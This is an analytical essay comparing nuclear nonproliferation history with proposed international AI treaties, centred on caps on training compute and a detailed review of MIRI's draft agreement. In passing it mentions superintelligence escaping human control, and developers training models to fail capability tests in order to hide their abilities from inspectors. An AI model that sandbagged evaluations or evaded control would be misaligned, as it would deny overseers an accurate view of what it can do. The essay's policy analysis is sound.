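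Political scientists used to explain the NPT either as a grand bargain that most states joined because it suited them or as a cartel in which the strong kept out the weak. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that neither could have worked without the other.

Most states in the model would prefer not to have nuclear weapons, provided that others don't have them either. A few want them regardless. If nobody stops those few, their neighbours have to reconsider, and only a superpower can coerce them. Coercion is a burden that each superpower would rather leave to the other, and a superpower that punishes its own client may push it to align with its rival. The superpowers therefore have to act together. But even two superpowers cannot coerce dozens of countries, so their cartel can work only if the bargain has already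 satisfied nearly everyone.

Some in the US government were tempted to cheat on such an arrangement. In September 1961 a senior State Department official proposed encouraging, and perhaps helping, India to test a bomb before China did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, saying it would lead "down a jungle path from which I see no exit".

Coe and Vaynman think that the superpowers changed their minds about proliferation because their own allies became harder to manage once they had the bomb or were about to get it. France was defying the United States within NATO, and China was defying the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman look for evidence of collusion in how the two governments negotiated and enforced the NPT, and in a data set they compiled of how each reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They find that the pattern fits their model, and conclude that the treaty and its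 enforcement have substantially reduced the number of nuclear states. Earlier studies had found little effect.

Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian who reviewed the article for Maddux's forum, accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes the article's explanation. He thinks the Soviets cared about Germany all along, and that trouble with China only made them more eager to settle matters in Europe. The Americans, he argues, changed course because the Soviet Union had become able to strike them. While the United States was safe from attack, it could share nuclear weapons with its allies to strengthen NATO. After the crises over Berlin and Cuba, each additional country able to fire those weapons put American cities in danger.

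The Moscow talks of 1963 support Nuti's view of the Soviet side. Khrushchev had already broken with China over nuclear weapons but still would not join in coercing it, and his diplomats kept bringing up Germany. Coe and Vaynman could reply that China was by then too large and too close to a bomb to coerce easily, and that their model requires collusion only where it is practical. That defence is reasonable, but it means the cartel worked against weaker states and failed to stop China, the state that had worried Kennedy most.

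*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that when several countries can supply nuclear technology, they compete for customers by relaxing their conditions, and a buyer can play them off against each other until it has what it needs for a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union prevented this by blocking competition among suppliers. Bell and colleagues (2023) give more of the credit to the United States alone, whose military and economic power and domestic consensus on proliferation made its threats and promises believable.

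These accounts lead to different expectations of the United States and China. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the two might begin to police other countries' AI after one of their own partners had used AI to defy them. If Nuti is right, they would first have to feel vulnerable to each other. Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did, a question that Coe and Vaynman leave open. That question has become more pressing in nuclear matters. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that growing competition between the great powers is eroding a non-proliferation system that superpower cooperation used to sustain, and warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia would damage it further.

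### How far the comparison with AI goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have taken over dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT succeeded because by 1968 each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands. They do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. By this standard the present looks more like 1946, because an American president who sees no reason to slow down while he is ahead does not think the United States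 and its rival are vulnerable to each other.

The physical side of the comparison is more encouraging. Chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and come from few suppliers, so Gheorghe's account of a closed market carries over fairly well. Hatz notes two limits, both from work by Sastry and colleagues. Chips give off no radiation that could reveal a hidden stock, and a trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy. Nuclear weapons can't be copied this way, since a country that stole a bomb design in 1960 still had to produce the uranium, and China needed four more years even after extensive Soviet help. But a country can run a stolen model as soon as it has enough chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

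Commercial use is a larger obstacle. The NPT could offer peaceful nuclear technology as compensation because peaceful and military uses differ measurably. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while bombs use about 90%. The same machines can produce both, but inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is. An AI model that writes software for a bank may also be able to break into a bank's computers. A cap on capability would therefore withhold the product that other countries want to buy, so an AI treaty would need to offer them something else.

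Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe address this problem in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could not tell military from civilian systems without seeing many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. This could make some limits on weapons possible, but it would not slow a race to superintelligence, which a company could win with a civilian model.

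Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, stress that governments built the bomb while private companies are building AI. This difference may matter less than it seems, because private companies also built nuclear reactors and governments still controlled what they exported. Vaynman and Volpe also expect companies to have commercial reasons to join a cartel, such as access to government contracts and to markets that would otherwise exclude them.

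The lack of a test event is a harder problem. The NPT could classify countries by whether they had tested a weapon before a set date, because an atomic explosion is unmistakable and other countries can detect it. No comparable event marks the arrival of a dangerous AI system, and testers already disagree by months about how advanced a given model is. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that haste makes developers cut corners. Kreps's worry seems well founded, but openness would address it without a faster race, and a treaty could require openness.

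The slow pace of the NPT negotiations is also a reason not to copy their diplomacy. The Soviets first responded favourably to American proposals for a non-proliferation agreement in August 1962, and the treaty opened for signature almost six years later. In that time China tested an atomic bomb and then a hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues expect that third entrants in AI would need only a couple of years to catch up with two leaders that had stopped.

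## Draft treaties that cap training compute

Governments might want an agreement quickly if they became alarmed about AI, and Scher and colleagues argue that they should have a text ready. Several groups have written drafts or detailed plans. Those that set a numerical limit ban training with more than that amount of compute, but the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

### The proposed caps

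In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, had taken about twenty times the ban's limit to train, so governments would have had to withdraw it. MIRI's 2025 draft avoids this problem by restricting new training while letting people keep using existing models.

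Three other proposals of 2025 also name numbers: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and other co-authors, and a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the limits:

| | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Speed licensed or monitored above (FLOP/s) |
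|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

Recent training runs span the same range. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and almost 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The companies don't publish these figures, so these are all outsiders' estimates.

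When Aguirre and Miotti proposed a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, that limit was at least twice the largest known run. It would have stopped the largest companies roughly where they were in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a cap that has no effect when diplomats first discuss it can start to limit training before they finish.

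MIRI's cap is a thousand times lower, below the compute used to train GPT-3.5. At fivefold annual growth, it would set developers back a little over four years in compute, but much less in capability because training methods have improved. DeepSeek-R1 took about one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3.5 and is far more capable. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) to leave a margin for better algorithms.

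The level of the cap also determines who could afford to break it. A four-month training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 250 H100s, assuming they run at 40% of peak speed, and these would cost about $8 million at MIRI's price. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 250,000 H100s, costing nearly $8 billion. A low cap keeps everyone further from dangerous systems, but hundreds of companies and most governments could afford to exceed it. A high cap leaves few potential violators to watch, but the models it permits may already be dangerous.

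### Totals, speeds and tiers

A limit on total training compute applies to a model, while a limit on speed applies to the computer that trains or runs it. Inspectors can work out a computer's speed by counting its chips, but to work out total training compute they also have to track what the chips did for months. A speed limit also sets a minimum time for reaching any total. A computer at Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need about four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, or nearly ten months if it ran at 40% of full speed. A computer at the limit in *A Narrow Path*, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, would need about three years at full speed and about eight at 40%, so that plan's speed limit is much stricter than its limit on total training compute.

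Compared with the hardware of 2026, both speed limits are stricter than they look. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. If these had been H100s, they would have run at exactly Aguirre's limit and produced only 3 or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching almost 10²⁷ FLOP in that time takes chips two or three times as fast, which puts the cluster over his limit. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the limits applied to whole clusters, its owner could use a fifteenth of that capacity for any one purpose under Aguirre's limit and a 150th under the limit in *A Narrow Path*.

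President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used Aguirre's figure only as a threshold for reporting. The requirement applied to clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast enough connections between the chips. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

MIRI's draft uses speed differently, by requiring anyone who links more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to put them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could do 10²² FLOP in about a week at full speed, but would need two years for 10²⁴, or five years at 40% of that speed. Anyone training in secret with no more than 16 H100s would therefore take a long time to break the ban. Someone could try to get round this by combining several small clusters, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same task.

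Most of the drafts have a lower tier, below the ban, in which developers may train but need permission or supervision. Without it, inspectors would know little about what developers could achieve just under the banned level. In MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit its code and data and may use only approved methods. Inspectors then test the resulting models. The tests would show whether small models were becoming dangerous, which would mean that the ban's threshold had become too high.

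MIRI separately caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the further training that developers give a finished model, for example to make it follow instructions or reason through problems. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them, so no treaty could recall those copies. If the only cap were 10²⁴ FLOP for new runs, a developer could start from one of these models and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of improvements. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's ability, whatever compute they take. That is closer to what governments care about, but someone has to judge in advance which modifications will increase ability.

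A treaty that caps training compute has to define its unit, as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did for tonnage. Chips work faster when they use less precise numbers, so a developer might try to lower its reported FLOP by changing the number format. The 2023 draft counts 32-bit operations. MIRI's draft counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

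### How a fixed cap loosens

If better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap *C* permits a model that would have needed *C* × *rᵗ* at the start. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to *C* / *rᵗ*.

MIRI's draft assumes that *r* is 3, based on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.83 a year. At *r* = 3, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years permit the same ability that required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 27 times as much, at the start. Holding ability constant would require lowering the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by then.

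Most newer estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of 6 for modern models, though it uses 3 in its own calculations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, has a best guess of 10 and an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the top of the range. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fare very differently at these rates:

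| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After three years the cap permits what this would have at the start (FLOP) | Cap needed by then to hold ability constant (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10× | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |
| 60× | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The thousandfold difference between MIRI's ban and Aguirre's equals three years of progress if progress is tenfold a year, or a little over six years if it is threefold.

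The sixtyfold rate in the bottom row is hard to believe. It implies that after three years of progress, a developer could match a good 2025 model with a quarter of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that OpenAI used in 2018 to train GPT-1, which could barely write coherent text. Even the tenfold rate is hard to accept. Epoch AI points out that it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and looks fairly similar in design.

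The estimates vary so much because outsiders know the training compute of few models. One common method is to choose a level of ability, find the model that reached it with the least training compute each year, and draw a line through what may be only a handful of points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found a median of about 10, with individual cases from 2 to 400, but warns that the method is unreliable. MIRI's estimate of 60 also depends on subjective weights for the different levels of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, who presumably had access to better data.

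A treaty that caps training compute would also change the rate of algorithmic progress, possibly by a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training compute grows. They are the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, called Chinchilla scaling. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the progress has come from using the same few ideas at larger scale, a cap on scale would slow it.

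This is encouraging for a treaty, but the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for more of the progress than better algorithms do, and a cap would do little to stop developers from improving their data. The height of the cap also matters, because developers under a cap of 10²⁷ would have to discover how to go beyond the frontier, while those under MIRI's lower cap would only have to reproduce, with less compute, what larger models could already do. They could also learn from those models, which would still be available. The fast catch-up rates may therefore apply to the lowest caps.

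Three seems too low as a planning assumption for a cap without limits on research, but it may be about right for a cap with them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months, and MIRI's draft includes such restrictions.

Lowering the cap every year could in theory hold AI ability constant, but the cap would soon be too low to enforce without stricter monitoring. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, can do about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP in four months at 40% of peak speed. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall below that level after two and a half years if training efficiency improved threefold a year, or after fourteen months if it improved tenfold. After that, anyone could exceed the cap within four months on an unmonitored cluster, so inspectors would have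 to monitor smaller clusters too.

The parties would also have to agree on each reduction. Miotti and Wasil left this to a yearly conference in Geneva. In MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body can change the cap at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. If either refuses, the old cap stays in force and becomes more permissive every month. If the cap instead fell automatically each year, both would have to agree to stop a reduction, but they would have to set the rate in advance. If they chose threefold a year and progress turned out to be tenfold, after three years the cap would permit 37 times as much effective compute as they had intended.

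### Capability thresholds

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities directly, but these are hard to predict before training. A treaty could still require states to stop, or to tighten a compute cap, once tests found a specified dangerous capability. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Scholefield and colleagues recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty" with provisions for mutual verification.

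A conditional treaty should be easier to sign than a cap. A government that doubts the danger expects the trigger never to be met, so it gives up little, while a government that fears the danger gets a commitment it could not otherwise get. They can disagree about the risk as long as they agree on what would prove it. But a government that signed because it thought the trigger was unlikely to be met has a strong reason to dispute the test if that happens.

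Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model suggests what the tests would have to look for. It covers any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. The test for direct harm is the easiest to imagine, since evaluators can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It is harder to set a threshold for help with AI research, because that help increases gradually. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI was helping them, but a treaty would need to specify the percentage at which the help became substantial.

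The existing drafts are even vaguer. Miotti and Wasil proposed banning "human-level" AI without specifying a test for it. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test. To avoid this problem, MIRI presumes in its draft that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

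Signatories could also disagree over which test to use. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On Epoch's separate index for software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A limit of 165 on the general index would have banned Astra and permitted Fable, while the same limit on the software index would have done the opposite. The best score on the general index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a few points amount to little time, but a company whose model was banned would certainly object, as would its government if the permitted model came from a rival country.

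A test can also miss some of what a model can do. The 2023 draft anticipated that new ways of prompting would draw more ability out of the same system, and further training can add more after the test. Companies now want high scores, and some train their models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work. Under a capability cap, they would want low scores on the tests that counted and could train a model to fail them. A good result shows an inspector that the model can do the task, but a bad one could mean inability, poor testing or deliberate concealment.

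The most serious problem is that the warning comes late. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Once a dangerous model exists, Barnett argues, its owner could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor where models are run as well as where they are trained, and look for much smaller clusters.

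Testing during training would help, and MIRI's draft lets inspectors demand copies of a partly trained model and pause the run if they find something worrying. Such testing would work if the model's abilities grew smoothly and the trigger were well below the level that governments feared. But a lower trigger would catch more harmless systems and make a conditional treaty more like a cap.

### Compute as a proxy for ability

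Governments can detect, deny and count compute more easily than algorithms, data or finished models, as Ansari notes. The European Union's AI Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and imposes extra duties on its developer.

One group of researchers has recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ because frontier training runs have grown so much. That makes sense for a law meant to pick out the most advanced models. But a treaty meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach has to lower its threshold over time, so a government that borrowed the European figure for a treaty would have to revise it downward.

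Critics can point out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5, by concentrating on the post-training of a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* argued in 2025 that this was temporary, because OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with little compute but had no time to scale it up under pressure from competition. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to need more compute than GPT-4.5 had, and GPT-6 Astra did. The comparison also counted only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. A treaty that counted only final runs would miss those experiments. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches over training settings, which should cover some of them.

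Outsiders also know less than they seem to about how training compute relates to performance. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains that where developers disclosed too little, its researchers estimated training compute from the model's performance. These estimates can hardly serve as independent evidence that compute predicts performance. Treaty inspectors would need the actual figures, which governments now get from the companies' own reports.

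A more serious objection is that a cap on training compute does not restrict reasoning at run time. Since late 2024, leading models have improved their answers by working on a problem for longer. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks the first reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer, which one estimate equates with 7.2 times as much training compute, or about two years of ordinary progress. Barnett replies that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of computing at run time, it may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This is a good answer for a single very hard problem, but it is less reassuring for a model that can do AI research, because even a modest number of copies could find algorithms that make the training cap obsolete. Aguirre's and Miotti's speed limits deal with this better than a cap on total training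 compute, if they also apply to running models.

Distillation weakens a cap in another way. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and used 3% of the compute to train. If that ratio held for modern models, which is far from certain, a developer could use less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that nearly matched one trained with 3 × 10²⁵. The cap would apply only to the student's compute. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but inspectors would then have to know where all the training data came from.

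Distillation could help third countries catch up, because any strong model the leaders leave on the market is a possible teacher. The usual reply is that a student model seldom surpasses its teacher, so distillation spreads existing abilities without creating new ones. This is mostly right for two leaders worried about superintelligence, but it is a weaker answer if they want to keep third countries below a given level of capability. MIRI's draft allows this risk because it treats existing models as safe. That assumption might not hold for a treaty signed several years later, with more capable models already in circulation.

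Scher and colleagues concede that a compute cap would fail if a new approach to AI needed far fewer chips. The parties would have time to adjust to steady efficiency gains of threefold a year, but they might not have time to adjust to a single large discovery. Their only defence against such a discovery is to restrict research, and those restrictions are much harder to verify than the number of chips.

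## The MIRI draft agreement

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is one provision in a fifteen-article draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The other articles cover who would run the agreement, which research would have to stop, how members could respond to cheating and how a country could leave. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They fear above all that superintelligence built with present methods would escape human control, and if both governments believed this, neither would want to build it first.

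The draft agreement has gone through several versions. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, August 2025) described one with sixteen articles, an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA and a limit of eight H100s outside monitored sites. By November the limit was 16 H100s, and the agency answered to a council of the two leading powers. The version Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the limits and the main arguments but omits the articles. They have also revised the full report to tighten its definition of a chip cluster.

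### A council of two

Under Article I, members may not develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. Because nobody knows how far off it is, they must also stop work that would bring it materially closer.

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members, the United States and China, also pay for it. They can admit other countries, or invite them to discussions without giving them a vote. The council appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits.

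The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body, so neither country could loosen the limits alone or be outvoted. China would have formal equality with the United States from the first day. Japan's naval officers demanded such equality in 1922 but did not get it.

The same consensus rule makes it hard for the council to police its own members. Any country in the agreement can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the council must approve it by consensus. As the draft stands, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and requiring the technical body to pass on to them everything it learns. A veto would also look like an admission of guilt. These safeguards may be enough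 while both governments want the agreement to survive, but the council could hardly settle a serious dispute between them.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires permission for those above 10²², and limits further training of existing models to 10²³. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, both American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any run that needs permission. The technical body can make exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, unless a council member objects.

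### What sixteen chips can do

Suppose that a company has exactly 16 H100s, the most that it may keep outside a monitored facility. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a long training run might get half of that. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the company's yearly output is:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The company's annual compute is 25 times the 10²² FLOP at which a run needs permission and a quarter of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban begins. Since the limits apply to each run separately, the company could legally train about 25 models a year, each just under 10²² FLOP. If it used all its compute for one illegal run, it would pass 10²² FLOP after two weeks and 10²⁴ after four years. Scher and colleagues get one week and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

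The 16-chip rule protects the upper limit well but the lower one much less, because the lower limit depends mostly on people obeying the law or reporting those who don't. Scher and colleagues set the lower limit at 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

The limit on post-training looks like the weakest of the three. The same company could download a strong open-weight model and, using unmonitored chips, pass 10²³ FLOP of post-training in less than five months, or in about ten weeks with 8-bit arithmetic.

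If a developer divided a run among several small clusters, inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were working together, which better methods of distributed training would make harder. The revised text also counts a cluster's memory, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s.

Governments would register the largest clusters first. The timetable in the report's Appendix D roughly matches the time that a cluster of each size would need to reach the ban:

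| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

An owner who began a forbidden run on the first day would therefore have little or no time to finish it before inspectors arrived, except in the very largest data centres. These priorities are sensible, but they don't quite fit Article V, which gives governments only 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

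### Restrictions on research

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to enforce. The latter includes work on distributed training, new ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chips, which use less electricity and so are easier to hide. The technical body would decide which of this research had to stop and which could continue under supervision. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on narrow uses, such as drug discovery or robots for a particular task, would remain unrestricted.

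Scher and colleagues think that governments could enforce limits on AI research because so few people do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The list of approved methods for medium-sized runs would also help, because an unfamiliar technique in a developer's code would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Offering researchers something in return has a precedent in an international centre founded in 1994, which employed former Soviet nuclear scientists on peaceful projects so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

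The figure of 5,000 is only partly reassuring, because about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions more have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. In his talk, Scher called the verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. That seems right, because governments could easily miss a small group with a good idea, even though they would probably notice a large laboratory that went on working in secret.

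American law could be another obstacle. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question.

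### Enforcement and withdrawal

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, call for sanctions or make the offender give up chips. But the two countries most able to build superintelligence both sit on the council, and the consensus rule would let either block a finding against itself.

Article XII also lets a member take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council if it has credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder measures such as sanctions, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise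 not to treat the attack as a provocation, and the council reviews it afterwards.

Scher and colleagues admit that most treaties do not state such threats. Their draft includes them because they think a clear threat deters better and written rules may prevent abuse. They cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1963, before China had a bomb, the US Joint Chiefs considered an open attack on its nuclear programme unrealistic. It is hard to believe that either China or the United States would accept a strike on its own data centres because it had promised to. Like the superpowers' cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons, this article would probably work better against weaker countries than between the two leaders.

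The agreement has no end date. A member can leave on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year it has to surrender or disable all its large clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions.

Surrendering chips matters far more than the length of the notice. A country that kept a cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed the cap within three hours of deciding to. It could therefore very easily start a breakout (an advance past the limit to gain a lead before others respond), though reaching superintelligence would presumably take much longer. A government that left in order to race would have a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each side could install switches that could permanently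 disable the other's clusters, or the two could keep important data centres in a third country that would seize them if either withdrew.

### The six stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. Their Appendix C describes a sequence of six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It is the fullest published account of how the two countries might get from no agreement to a halt. It lists what the governments would do at each stage but not what each government would gain, and the gains would often be unequal.

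In stage one, the two leaders jointly declare certain uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Each country starts tracking its own chips and research, and both pay for work on verification. The benefits are small and about equal. Each country gets a promise it can't easily check and gives up no AI systems. The tracking is probably worth more than the promise, because a government that doesn't know where its own chips are can't later make a declaration its rival will believe.

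Stage two adds secure channels between senior officials, so that neither side mistakes a sudden advance for preparation for an attack. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles these. Each country also gives the other a confidential annual report on the capabilities, hardware and data centre locations of its most important AI systems. Each gives notice before very large training runs, but does not have to share its algorithms or model weights.

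China would learn what American companies had built but not yet released, which would help it judge how far behind it was. The United States would learn where China kept its chips, which American officials can't work out from sales records alone. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The two governments negotiate the limits in stage three and test the methods for checking how chips are used. Both find out whether the inspections work before relying on them. The United States benefits more from this order because it keeps its lead during the talks. But both governments would have a reason to hide some chips and to train as much as they could before the limits took effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with registering clusters gradually, which gives states more time to set up secret data centres.

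The two sides make their main exchange in stage four, when the agreement takes effect. The United States stops at the frontier in return for some assurance that China won't pass it. China gives up trying to catch up, but it gets an equal vote and probably American chips, since Article VI presumes that the technical body will approve sales of AI chips between members. That rule would be hard to reconcile with today's American export controls. Washington could still keep chipmaking machines out of China, because their sale needs the council's consensus. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan complicates this part of the plan. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips that AI hardware needs.

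In stage five, both countries use the halt to work on the problems that made it necessary. They study how to make superintelligence safe, prepare for unemployment and misuse, and look for ways to keep a few people from gaining too much power. The benefit is the same for both countries if both believe the danger is real.

Stage six is the safe development of superintelligence. The report suggests some relaxation conditions, which would raise or lift the limit once met. They include a field of safety research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. None of these has a measurable test, and either country could veto the decision to restart. Scher and colleagues also don't say how the two countries would share the results. This is a serious gap, because a government that expected to do badly after the restart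 would have good reason to prevent it.

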